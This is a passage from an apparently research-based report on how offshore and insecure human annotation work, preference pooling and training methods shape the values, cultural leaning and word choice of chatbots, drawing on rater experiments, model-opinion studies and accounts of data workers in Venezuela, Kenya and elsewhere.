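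Reading in a second language probably did not cause the national differences in Davani and colleagues' experiment. If people react less emotionally in a language they learned later, Egyptians and Brazilians should have found the English comments less offensive than Americans did. They found them more offensive, so the gap might have been wider if everyone had read the comments in their first language.

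### Which questions each view fits

Supporters of offshore annotation have the better case on subjects where religion, law or history gives most people in a country a shared starting point. Examples from the rating data include insults to a church and remarks about homosexuality. Even a few raters from a country can help on these subjects. These subjects make up a minority of the items in safety datasets, and probably a smaller share of ordinary requests to a chatbot.

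Critics have a better case on tone and readability, such as whether an answer sounds polite or whether someone with little schooling could follow it. Education affected both politeness ratings and reading among Americans, and graduates, even from several countries, can't tell us how people who left school at 14 would react. But this evidence comes from a few tasks in one rich country, and the effect on politeness was modest.

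Country and schooling predict little about how people judge questions that divide people everywhere, such as how frank to be when the truth might hurt someone's feelings. On these questions, a developer's results will depend more on the moral outlook of the individuals it happens to hire, particularly if a few people supply most of the judgments.

Raters' own values matter least when the client defines its terms closely, but they still have some influence. Davani and colleagues gave half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences in that group were about a fifth weaker, by the usual test statistic, but still clearly significant. The definition mentioned profanity and hurtful words meant to insult someone, so participants still had to decide which words were hurtful.

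The critics' central comparison, between graduates and less educated people in the same country, remains the least studied. Rating experiments in English rarely include Kenyans or Indians who left school early, so it is unclear whether Nairobi graduates differ from other Kenyans by 2 points or 20 on a question about religion.

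## How much of a recorded judgment reaches the finished model

Raters in Nairobi may judge an answer differently from raters in Ohio. A developer who has recorded both sets of choices still has to combine them, decide which to keep, and use them to train a model that has already learned from a lot of other text. Each step can shrink the difference between the two groups' judgments, and some can enlarge it.

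### Pooling the choices

Suppose a pool has two equally large groups. In the first, 80% prefer answer A to answer B, and in the second, 40% do. Across the pool, 60% prefer A, so the developer trains the model toward A, even though most of the second group preferred B. Three-quarters of the choices for B came from the second group.

A reward model fitted to every individual choice keeps some trace of this split, because it gives A a lead of only 0.41. The last stage of training can remove the trace. If that stage fully succeeds, the model's odds of giving A instead of B become:

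odds after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start and β is 1, it ends up giving A 60% of the time, the same share as in the pool. If β is 0.1, a common setting in some methods, it gives A about 98% of the time, and users who share the second group's tastes will hardly ever see the answer they would have liked. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the model can choose among many answers, but a low penalty still tends to amplify the majority's preference.

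Majority labels lose information earlier, because the developer asks several people about each item and records only the most common verdict. With five raters drawn at random from this pool, that verdict would be A about 68% of the time, and the reward model would learn a lead of 0.77 for A instead of 0.41.

### Keeping the disagreement

Developers could instead store the whole spread of answers, or train a model to predict what each rater would choose. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the second approach. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* explains that the model predicts a rater's label from the text and the rater's identity and demographic traits. The developer then chooses the make-up of an imaginary panel and combines its members' predicted labels. In the example above, a panel of three people from the first group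 and nine from the second would split evenly between A and B. Someone still has to choose the panel, but that choice is at least visible.

Another approach is to make the model's answers vary as people's do. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does this by training models on survey data that record how many people gave each answer. A model that matched the pool above would give A 60% of the time. This suits simulating public opinion better than advising a single user, who would get one answer or the other by chance. For advice, a model might do better to lay out several reasonable views, or to adopt a viewpoint when the user asks for one.

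Keeping raters' disagreements in the training data can change how a model behaves. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related subjects. Raters of the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on the ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. Training on all the ratings reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on majority verdicts did.

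Some of that benefit may come from having more training data. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 different answers, so taking one verdict per answer leaves far fewer training examples. Reducing toxic output is also a different goal from representing a minority's views, since a minority may well want an answer that the majority calls toxic.

The same experiment also tests whether changing the raters changes the model. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The make-up of the pool therefore affected the finished model, though the choice of how to treat disagreement had a larger effect. A version with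 Kenyan and American raters would bear directly on offshore annotation.

Chalkidis found that academics were actively researching how to represent many viewpoints, but found no established developers using that research.

### Which choices developers use

Some recorded choices never reach the reward model. OpenAI dropped ties from the InstructGPT data. Anthropic let its crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. If people in one country mark strong preferences more often than people in another, a rule like Anthropic's gives them more influence. For Llama 2, Meta kept the strength ratings and trained the reward model to score two answers further apart when the rater's preference was stronger.

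Developers may mix the choices that remain with those of people they never hired. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on its crowdworkers' choices. Meta combined its own comparisons with data that Anthropic and OpenAI had published, so Anthropic's American crowdworkers and the partly Filipino group who compared summaries of Reddit posts for OpenAI both contributed a little to Llama 2. Even a complete list of a developer's own raters would omit such people.

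### Where a model gets its stances

Preference learning may not be the source of a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout training and asked them 550 contested questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%.

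The models acquired most of their stances while learning to imitate example answers, before any preference learning. Two popular sets of examples had different effects on a small Llama model. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised the Llama model's probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, whose examples were written by a language model, contained mostly supportive answers and made the Llama model more supportive.

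Preference learning then changed fairly little. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Most shifts were much smaller, probably because the chosen and rejected answers in the two preference datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. A rater who opposes immigration can't express that view by choosing between two neutral answers.

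When the team created pairs of answers with opposite stances, the result depended on the training algorithm. One widely used method, which trains the main model directly on the preferences, raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. The older method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT barely changed the model because a penalty kept it near its starting point, but the model moved more when the penalty was weaker.

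The experiment provides no direct evidence about offshore raters, because one preference dataset came from Anthropic's American crowdworkers and the other from AI feedback. The models were also small. But the results suggest that raters who write example answers influence a model's stances more than raters who compare answers. OpenAI's 40 contractors did both, so their written replies deserve at least as much attention as their rankings. The experiment also suggests that when developers choose which answers to show raters, they determine how much a comparison can convey about values.

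### American opinions before and after feedback

The best-known attempt to connect raters with a model's opinions is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested models from 2022 and earlier. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. They compared each model's answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, using a score that falls as the answers get further apart. If everyone in a group thinks guns contribute "a great deal" to violence, a model that answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that answers "not at all" scores 0.

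Models that had learned only to predict text were closest to Americans who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Roman Catholic. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and closer to people without a religion than to Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists. One of these models put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions, including approval of Joe Biden, which made it more uniform than any real group of Democrats. A small β in the odds formula would be expected to cause this kind of sharpening, though the study didn't test that explanation.

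Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups match the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young graduates. The match is good on education but poor on religion, because Bangladeshis were one of the largest national groups among the contractors and most people in Bangladesh are Muslim. OpenAI published nothing about the contractors' incomes, but people who rate text for a living in Dhaka or Manila are unlikely to resemble high-income Americans. OpenAI's own researchers, who chose the contractors and wrote their instructions, match these groups at least as well as the contractors do.

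Age is also weak evidence that the contractors' opinions shaped the models. The feedback-trained models represented Americans over 65 poorly, and almost none of the contractors were that old. But the models without human feedback represented older people poorly too, so the contractors can't be the whole reason. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the models without feedback. The results show that OpenAI's later training changed whose opinions the models resembled, but not whether the raters, their instructions or the example answers caused the change.

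The study could not have detected a shift toward Filipino or Bangladeshi opinion either, because all 60 comparison groups were American.

### Cultural leaning in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers did compare models with people in many countries, and most found that the models leaned toward the United States and similar countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between eight models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and six countries on a set of cultural dimensions. The United States was the closest by far. It was still the closest when the researchers told the models to answer as someone from a particular country, although this instruction moved seven of the eight models closer to the countries overall.

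Models from China show a similar pattern. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models align very closely with the United States when questioned in English. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) scored the similarity of DeepSeek-R1's opinions to those of Americans at 0.90 and to those of Egyptians at 0.79. The score for Chileans was within a few thousandths of the score for Americans. In earlier work listed by *Measuring the Machine* (2026), GPT-3.5 was closest to the United States and Uruguay. It is more accurate to say that models lean toward a cluster of countries than toward America alone.

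*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models on the values of 40 countries. The models identified a country's present values fairly well but were unreliable on how those values had changed. A model may therefore accurately describe what most Egyptians think about divorce and still give advice that would sound normal in California. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT models' answers closer to local values for 71–81% of countries but did not remove the Western default.

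These results count against a strong version of the view that offshore annotation broadens AI. GPT-3.5 dates from the period when OpenAI was using Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors, yet its answers still differed sharply from those of people in non-Western societies. The contractors may still have moved the model somewhat closer to Asian opinion than it would otherwise have been. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because that would require a version of the same model trained without their work.

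The measurements don't show that Western raters caused the leaning, either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* warns that annotators from mostly WEIRD populations would bias the reward. That is plausible, but the text that models first learn from could produce the same leaning. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that American English had an advantage over British English at every stage it examined, starting with the text used for initial training. Two companies on different continents are more likely to share that text than to share raters.

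*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared open models before and after their later training and found that the changes differed between model families. It tentatively attributes this to developers' different training aims. Meta describes extensive work on helpfulness and safety, while some others describe little more than training to follow instructions. The paper doesn't trace the difference to raters.

Models' preferences also vary less than people's, with or without feedback. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found much less variety among the models. A model therefore probably leaves out many people's preferences even in the country whose average it comes closest to.

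### The dispute over "delve"

Perhaps the most popular evidence that offshore raters affect chatbots is the word "delves", which became far more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. In the abstracts of biomedical papers, it rose from 0.2 uses per million words in 2020 to 14 in 2024. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern wrote in the *Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and proposed that African workers had passed the habit on to the model.

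The known facts about OpenAI's workforce fit this poorly. None of the InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality was Nigerian, though the nationalities of more than half are unknown. The best-documented African work on ChatGPT took place in Kenya, where Sama's employees classified disturbing content. A person who marks a passage as violent neither writes text for the model to imitate nor chooses between two wordings.

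Word counts don't support the proposal either. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) searched a large collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana weren't near the top. The collection runs from 2010 to after ChatGPT's release, so some of these uses may come from chatbots. It also covers news rather than business correspondence. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) searched an older collection of national varieties and found none in which words like "delve" were especially common. But most of the national samples contain only about a million words. A word that occurs once or twice per million would hardly appear in them, so this search could easily have missed a real difference.

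Ugwuanyi also objects to the way people discussed the word. Hern called it a "final indignity" that African English now sounded like AI. The investor Paul Graham treated "delve" in an email as a sign that ChatGPT had written it, and many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. If employers and teachers follow Graham, they will wrongly suspect African writers of using ChatGPT, whether or not African raters influenced its use of the word.

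### Experiments on word choice

The evidence better supports a broader claim, that some part of a chatbot's later training, possibly human feedback, makes it overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a Llama model, one with the later training and one without, continue the same scientific abstracts. The version with the later training used "nuanced" about 80 times as often as the other. It used 814 words significantly more than the other version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had.

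Llama's later training includes much besides human choices, so Juzek and Ward also tested people's preferences directly. They recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the people who do annotation work. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had many of the words that Llama's later training had made more common. They chose that abstract 52.4% of the time.

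Juzek and Ward describe this preference as highly significant. Their main test, however, treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although the same people and the same 30 pairs of abstracts appear again and again. Their second analysis does allow for the repetition. It gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. That is compatible with no preference at all. (The published significance level for this analysis compares 52.4% with zero, which isn't the relevant question.)

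The experiment also can't settle the dispute over "delve", because the researchers removed every abstract that contained it or any of 20 other notorious AI words. They included no British or American participants, so a real preference might be African or might be common to readers everywhere. They suggest that raters' youth or the nature of the task could explain such a preference as well as their dialect. In the 2024 study, Juzek and Ward tested "delve" on 201 people in India. When the word was in the opening sentence, participants preferred the other abstract about 58% of the time, perhaps because they had come to associate the word with AI.

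Even a very slight preference could matter if training enlarges it. If a model starts out equally likely to choose either of two wordings and β is 0.1, a 52.4% preference among raters would lead it to choose the favored wording about 72% of the time. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that people who compare answers slightly favor those with a "rather than" clause, and that all four reward models in the study scored a sentence higher with such a clause than without it. Those effects were also modest, and people may have preferred the answers with the phrase for other reasons.

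Findings from other languages make a Nigerian origin less likely. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 continued texts in 34 languages, it overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of them. Raters could still be responsible, because a preference formed in English might carry over into other languages. But the preference seems to be for a formal style that many countries teach, so it can't be traced to a particular country.

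### Style and values

If new evidence traced the model's use of "delve" to raters in Lagos, it would show that those raters' choices had reached the model, but not that the model had learned what Nigerians think about religion, family or politics. The finding would still be useful, because people who think raters hardly matter might doubt that their choices reach the model at all.

A rater can reward a word without agreeing with the sentence it is in. An essay for the death penalty and an essay against it can both use the word "delve". If a rater chooses between two versions of the essay in favor, the choice can teach the model vocabulary but not whether the rater supports the death penalty. Bhatia and colleagues found that many preference pairs differ in style but little in stance. The same dataset could therefore change a model's vocabulary a good deal and its opinions very little.

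A model's American spelling and phrasing don't prove that American values prevailed, because a rater in Nairobi can choose a respectful answer over a disrespectful one when both are in American English. To detect the raters' values, researchers would have to vary the raters and then test the model on questions where the raters' countries disagree.

### Judgments made by models

Since 2022, developers have used AI feedback to shift more of the judging from people to models. In a related method, a model writes an answer that follows the developer's principles, and the developer pairs it with one written without them. The developer already knows which answer should be preferred, so nobody has to rate the pair.

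Value-laden judgments were among the first that developers stopped collecting from annotators. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to make models harmless, and described it as a way to give Claude explicit values instead of those implied by human feedback. Some of its principles draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also train them to reason about written policies. In both cases, the people who write the text make decisions that contractors might otherwise have made hundreds of times.

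Human raters' judgments can still enter indirectly, because the model that does the judging learned from people earlier. WildChat's conversations, for example, carry GPT-3.5's tendency toward neutrality, and models trained on them pick it up. Contractors who rewarded cautious answers in 2022 may therefore have influenced models that OpenAI had nothing to do with, though OpenAI's instructions may explain more of that influence.

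A model's judgments resemble those of some social groups more than others, so it is not a neutral substitute for the people it replaces. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgments of offensive comments with those of the raters in Davani and colleagues' 21-country experiment, and found that the groups a model most resembled varied by model. A developer that switches to a newer judging model may therefore unintentionally change whose views it favors.

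### Specialists and offshore workers in 2026

The human work has also moved toward specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and Micro1, which recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Some of these specialists earn $150 an hour or more. Much of this work requires expertise, such as knowing whether a contract clause is valid, but a journalist who judges an article's tone also makes choices about values.

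Some specialists live outside rich countries. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) found hundreds and sometimes thousands of LinkedIn advertisements for "AI tutors" in South Africa. The number of people working may be much smaller, because an advertisement may not lead to a job and the article's subtitle describes a recruitment strategy for winning contracts from technology companies.

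Kenya lost a major client in 2026 when Meta ended its contract with Sama, whose employees in Nairobi had moderated content and done AI training work for Meta. Moderators constantly make value judgments, but mostly about what users may post, and only some of those judgments become training data. Other moderation and annotation work continues in Kenya. Koebler found in March 2026 that nearly everyone he spoke to in Nairobi had done data labeling or content moderation or knew someone who had. WageIndicator reports that the outsourcing firm CloudFactory offers three- and six-month contracts for new projects there. One labeler with eight years' experience mentioned prompting the models behind ChatGPT and Claude as well as tagging photographs, which suggests that some Kenyans still contribute directly to chatbots.

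The available figures are too old to show how many annotators Venezuela has now. The estimate of 200,000 registrations dates from 2018, and the main survey of Venezuelan workers ended in 2023. Even a large workforce might contribute few judgments about values, since the Venezuelan boom came from labeling images for self-driving cars.

No developer publishes the share of value-laden rating that it sends offshore, so any estimate is partly a guess. If models now make 70 to 90% of these judgments, and offshore workers make 20 to 50% of the rest, the offshore share is 2 to 15%. The models' share is the less certain of the two assumptions. Meta's statement that models generated most of its data may mean that models wrote the answers and people still compared them. If people make half of the judgments and most of them work offshore, the offshore share could exceed 25%.

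People who make only a small share of the judgments can still have substantial influence, because developers can use them to check the judging model, settle cases that are difficult for it, or test the finished product. But a developer might ask offshore workers only whether the judging model had followed its principles, and they would then have little to decide.

### Where disclosure runs out

Anthropic has come closest to confirming that paid raters still compare answers. Its documentation for Claude 3 lists selecting preferred outputs among their tasks but doesn't name a country. Most of the other recent documents that Chalkidis examined don't explain how, or even whether, developers use human choices.

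The outsourcing firms can't easily supply the missing information. Wangari and Vaidyanathan report in *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* that contracts often limit what these firms can reveal about their clients. A new map shows their workers in 39 African countries, but some intermediaries didn't comply sufficiently with legal requests for data about workers. A map of employers also doesn't show how many of those workers judge chatbot answers and how many draw boxes around cars, which is the information that matters most here.

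Outsiders can examine a few of the recorded judgments directly. Of the six model families Chalkidis surveyed, only Anthropic's early work came with a public set of preference data, about 160,000 comparisons by American crowdworkers. OpenAI had earlier released about 179,000 comparisons from its summarization project, whose labelers included Filipinos. Researchers can retrain models on either set, but Anthropic's contains no offshore judgments, and OpenAI's is mostly about how well a few sentences summarize a Reddit post.

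## Whether insecure work changes the answers raters give

Even if a developer keeps every recorded judgment, it learns only what raters chose to report. A worker in Caracas who sees nothing wrong with a comment may mark it offensive anyway because she expects the client to want that answer and she needs the work. If raters do this, hiring more Venezuelans would add little Venezuelan opinion to the model.

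This pressure works the same way whatever a rater believes. If it is strong, it supports the view that raters' own values hardly affect their answers, and it weakens the critics' worry that the values of young graduates who are short of money will dominate. Insecure work could also make raters hurried or tired, which would mostly add errors.

### What a candid answer costs

An invented example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a task pays 10 cents, and the answer the client expects has a 95% chance of being accepted, while the worker's candid answer has a 60% chance. The expected answer earns 9.5 cents on average and the candid one earns 6, so candor costs the worker 3.5 cents. If the candid answer also adds half a percentage point to the risk of losing an income of $200 a month, that costs the worker another dollar on average (0.005 × $200), nearly 30 times the lost pay.

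The 10 cents is realistic, since AFP reports that Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five platforms from Medellín, earns between 5 and 25 cents a task. The half percentage point is a guess. It is a large risk, because a worker who took it 100 times would have a 39% chance of losing the income.

The cost depends mostly on how much a rater relies on the work. For someone who makes $20 a month on the platform, the same added risk costs 10 cents instead of a dollar. For someone who makes $200 but could quickly find other work at $150, it costs 25 cents for each month on the lower pay. The share of raters who depend on the income varies widely between countries and platforms, so the same rule could keep some workers from giving their honest judgment while hardly affecting others.

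The client also has to notice a candid answer for it to cost the worker anything. If the client checks one answer in 20 and the worker can't tell which, the average cost of candor falls from about $1.04 to about 5 cents. That is still half the pay for the task, but a worker with a strong opinion might accept it. For most InstructGPT comparisons, OpenAI had no second opinion to compare with the contractor's choice.

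Finally, the risk of losing work has to depend on the answer a rater gives. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces, reports that Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. A workers' group told 404 Media that at least dozens of people had suddenly lost access to Mechanical Turk, some with earnings still in their accounts. Such losses make the work precarious, but they give workers a reason to conform only if workers believe that agreeing with clients would have protected them.

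### Payment on approval

On many platforms, workers earn nothing for an answer the client rejects. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's terms, clients are not to reject work "without good cause", but the client is the first to judge whether there is good cause. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a client called AI Insights that rejected workers' tasks in bulk and then returned to the platform under a new name. The terms that Silva reviewed for the research organization SOMO also include a waiver of collective legal action, which makes it harder for workers to challenge such a client as a group.

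Not every platform works this way. Fairwork (2025) found that seven of the online platforms it studied had systems to pay workers on time for all the work they completed. The seven included Clickworker and Prolific, which researchers often use to reach raters.

A rejection can also shut a worker out of future work, because many clients admit only workers with a high approval rate. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk and kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete forms. The median minimum rate that respondents considered reasonable was 98%. A worker with 100 completed tasks can stay at that rate with two rejections and a worker with 5,000 can do so with 100, so newcomers have the most reason to avoid answers that might be rejected.

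Workers can also avoid clients whose habits they dislike. In the survey, 36% said that a client's record of approving work influenced whether they started a task, and 40% said it influenced their effort. A client's approval record therefore affects who answers as well as what they answer. A student earning pocket money can skip a client that rejects too much work, while someone who needs the money that day may have to accept the task and guess which answers the client will approve.

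The survey's best evidence of untruthful answers concerns questions about the workers themselves. About 80% said they would answer untruthfully if a question seemed to violate their privacy, and 17% would do so if they feared that someone might use the answer against them. More than half said they would answer untruthfully about their age, and about a third said the same about their education. Some worried that clients would hold their education against them. Demographic surveys of raters may therefore contain errors, particularly if workers think a client will see the results.

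### Bans without explanations

Posada's *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* gives the most detailed account of how platforms punish wrong answers. Between February and August 2021, he interviewed 38 Latin American data workers in Spanish, most of them Venezuelans living in Venezuela. He found them mainly by posting in 11 open online groups for workers on three platforms, which he refers to by invented names.

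All three platforms tested workers on items the client had already labeled, and an algorithm banned workers from a task if their labels differed from the client's. A platform might also show the same item twice and ban a worker who answered differently the second time. Workers received no reasons and could not appeal. In more serious cases, the platform closed the worker's account, and the worker lost any unpaid earnings.

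Most of the people Posada interviewed said that platforms supplied most of their household's income, and many said all of it. One worker, Mario, was in a program that paid by the hour. He complained one morning that the platform hadn't counted a night's work, and by that evening it had removed him from the group. Workers on the same platform used Facebook to discuss a strike, but the strike never happened. Posada attributes this to their dependence on the platform.

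These interviews show that the penalty in the invented example exists and that workers feared it, but not how often it changed their answers. Members of online groups may have more complaints than other workers, or be more committed to the job. Much of the work was image labeling for self-driving cars, so workers had few moral opinions to suppress. One of the platforms did handle content moderation, where the same test could penalize workers for real disagreement about what is offensive.

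Workers on that platform could choose their tasks. One worker, Alcides, avoided classifying pornography because his younger siblings were at home. If many people do the same, judgments about sexual content will come from workers who mind it less or need the money more, even if everyone answers candidly.

*How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, draws on better data on pay. Remotasks gave the researchers records of the hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments of everyone in Remotasks Plus Venezuela, a program that ran from March 2020 to April 2021 and offered training and a minimum hourly wage. Many participants came to rely on it as their main income. The researchers found that the criteria for bonuses, sanctions and added hours were unclear, and that paid hours were capped. They also set out to learn whether sanctions followed drops in quality, but their conference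 abstract doesn't report the answer.

That answer would matter, because workers who can't tell what causes a sanction can't be sure that conforming will prevent one. Some may become more careful to give the expected answer, while others may decide that the outcome is mostly luck and answer as they like. Opaque rules could strengthen or weaken the pressure to conform, depending on what workers think the rules are.

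### Firms with something to lose

At an outsourcing firm, one rejected label doesn't usually reduce the day's pay, but employees may still fear for their jobs. Pidoux and colleagues cite research on Sama that describes short-term contracts, excessive surveillance and a "broader culture of fear", though Sama's managers responded by promising improvements.

The firms also depend on their clients. Silva found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of an intermediary's revenue. Google supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended its contract with the company in 2024, a year after American raters on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted greater efficiency. Appen then had to cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 of its own employees.

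A manager who could lose a third of the firm's income has good reason to want labels the client will like. That pressure can reach raters through training and review even if nobody threatens them. So permanent contracts might not free raters to disagree, because the firm would still reject labels that could annoy its client.

### Speed and fatigue

Piece rates penalize slow answers as well as rejected ones. At 10 cents a task, a worker who spends 90 seconds on each earns $4 an hour, and one who spends six minutes earns $1. The slower worker may be thinking harder about whether an answer is fair, but the platform doesn't pay for the extra time.

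Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes this pressure among Brazilians whose work for Meta through Appen required judgment. They checked posts and advertisements on subjects such as politics and the floods that had devastated part of the country. They had to evaluate 40 posts an hour at about 10 cents each, and in many cases were not paid at all. In the United States, a former Appen rater who assessed Google's chatbot Bard complained in 2023 that he might have two minutes for an answer that took 15 to verify (Fortune, *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*, 2023).

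A rater with two minutes can't check most facts, so they may choose the answer that sounds more confident or looks more complete. A reward model would learn that preference even though it reflects little about the rater's values. Adding more hurried raters won't cancel the error if most of them take the same shortcuts.

Forcing workers to slow down by setting a minimum task time may not help. In a survey by Huang and colleagues, 42% of Mechanical Turk workers said they did other things until the time had passed. High pay could also cause rushing, since one respondent said people hurried through well-paid tasks before others could take them.

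Long or irregular hours cause fatigue. Posada found that on two of the platforms, tasks could appear in the early morning and disappear soon afterward. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms* summarizes a report by the campaign group Equidem, in which workers described days of up to 20 hours and pay cuts for missing targets. These allegations come from the worst cases and do not describe typical hours.

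Raters may flag fewer offensive posts as they tire. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, review an experiment in which people who labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language flagged fewer of them as the task went on. The experiment couldn't show why. The raters may have become bored, or extreme tweets may have made later ones seem mild. If fatigue is the cause, long shifts would produce datasets with less content flagged, even if what the workers find offensive hadn't changed.

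Families sometimes deal with fatigue by sharing the work. María and Rogelio, a Venezuelan couple in Posada's study, worked on two computers, and three of their four children filled in while the parents ate or rested. Posada also found families working under a single account. A developer that recorded such an account as one middle-aged woman would attribute several people's judgments to her, and might mistake the differences between those judgments for inconsistency.

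### Guides and chatbots

Workers who can't ask a client what it wants may ask each other. Most of the people Posada interviewed knew little English, the language of the instructions. Some paid $3 to $5 a month to join private groups whose members shared guides in Spanish, with explanations, tips for working faster and answers to clients' questions.

Such guides help people understand the task, but they also make workers' answers less independent. If 20 workers follow one guide on a doubtful case, the client sees 20 matching labels that reflect one person's interpretation, and may conclude that the case was clear. Platforms that forbid outside discussion might prevent this, but they would also leave workers without help on instructions they can't read well. Appen's terms, for example, bar workers from discussing confidential information in outside groups.

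Workers may also have good reasons to want to know a client's purpose. When a question about sentiment or another subjective matter confused them, 69% of respondents in the Mechanical Turk survey wanted to know what the question was for. Knowing this would help a conscientious worker apply the right standard, but it would equally help a worker who only wanted to guess the answer the client would accept.

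Raters can guess faster by using a chatbot. Dias found that the Brazilian fact-checkers often turned to ChatGPT because they had little time and poor guidelines. In a 2023 experiment that Huang and colleagues cite, between 33% and 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarize text. The tools and the controls have changed a great deal since then, and people have more reason to use a chatbot when writing a summary than when choosing the better of two answers.

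Suppose that human raters split evenly between answers A and B, and that a chatbot always picks A. If a third of the raters let the chatbot decide, A will receive two thirds of the choices. The developer will think it has found a human preference for A, although the result mostly reflects an existing model's choices. Insecure work can both encourage and deter this shortcut, because low piece rates make it attractive but raters fear losing their accounts. Toloka, for instance, forbids workers to copy text from automated tools in writing tasks and warns that it may freeze their accounts and withdrawals if they do.

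### What higher pay changes

If low pay caused most of these problems, raising it should improve the answers. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested this with 307 people who labeled images. Some received a base payment of £4.50, while others could earn £3 more for accurate work. The bonus increased pay by up to two thirds but raised accuracy by only 3%.

The experiment is a weak guide to tasks that involve value judgments, because it measured accuracy against known correct answers. If raters were judging whether jokes are offensive, a bonus for "accuracy" would partly reward them for agreeing with whoever set the answers. A bonus also doesn't make work more secure. It makes more of a rater's pay depend on the client's verdict, so it could increase the pressure to conform.

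In the Mechanical Turk survey, 73% of workers said bonuses increased their effort and 49% said higher ordinary pay did. But several doubted that clients would pay the bonus, and workers preferred reliable, reasonable pay to uncertain, very high pay. A developer that wants candid judgments should probably put extra money into guaranteed pay before rewards for agreement.

### Inconsistent raters in the United States

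If insecure raters hurry or guess, they might also contradict themselves more often. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. How well this finding applies to offshore annotation depends partly on who the raters were.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific to rate 150 requests that someone might send to a chatbot. They paid participants $15 an hour and excluded eight others who failed attention checks. The researchers told participants to use their own values, so participants did not have to guess a client's opinion.

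Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and compared this with the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. They then split the participants at the median, so removing the inconsistent raters excluded half the participants.

The published 18.6% doesn't match the detailed results. In simulations that drew five raters for each request, 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Adding the two gives 18.7%, close to the published figure, but the 11 changes came from removing the more consistent raters. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

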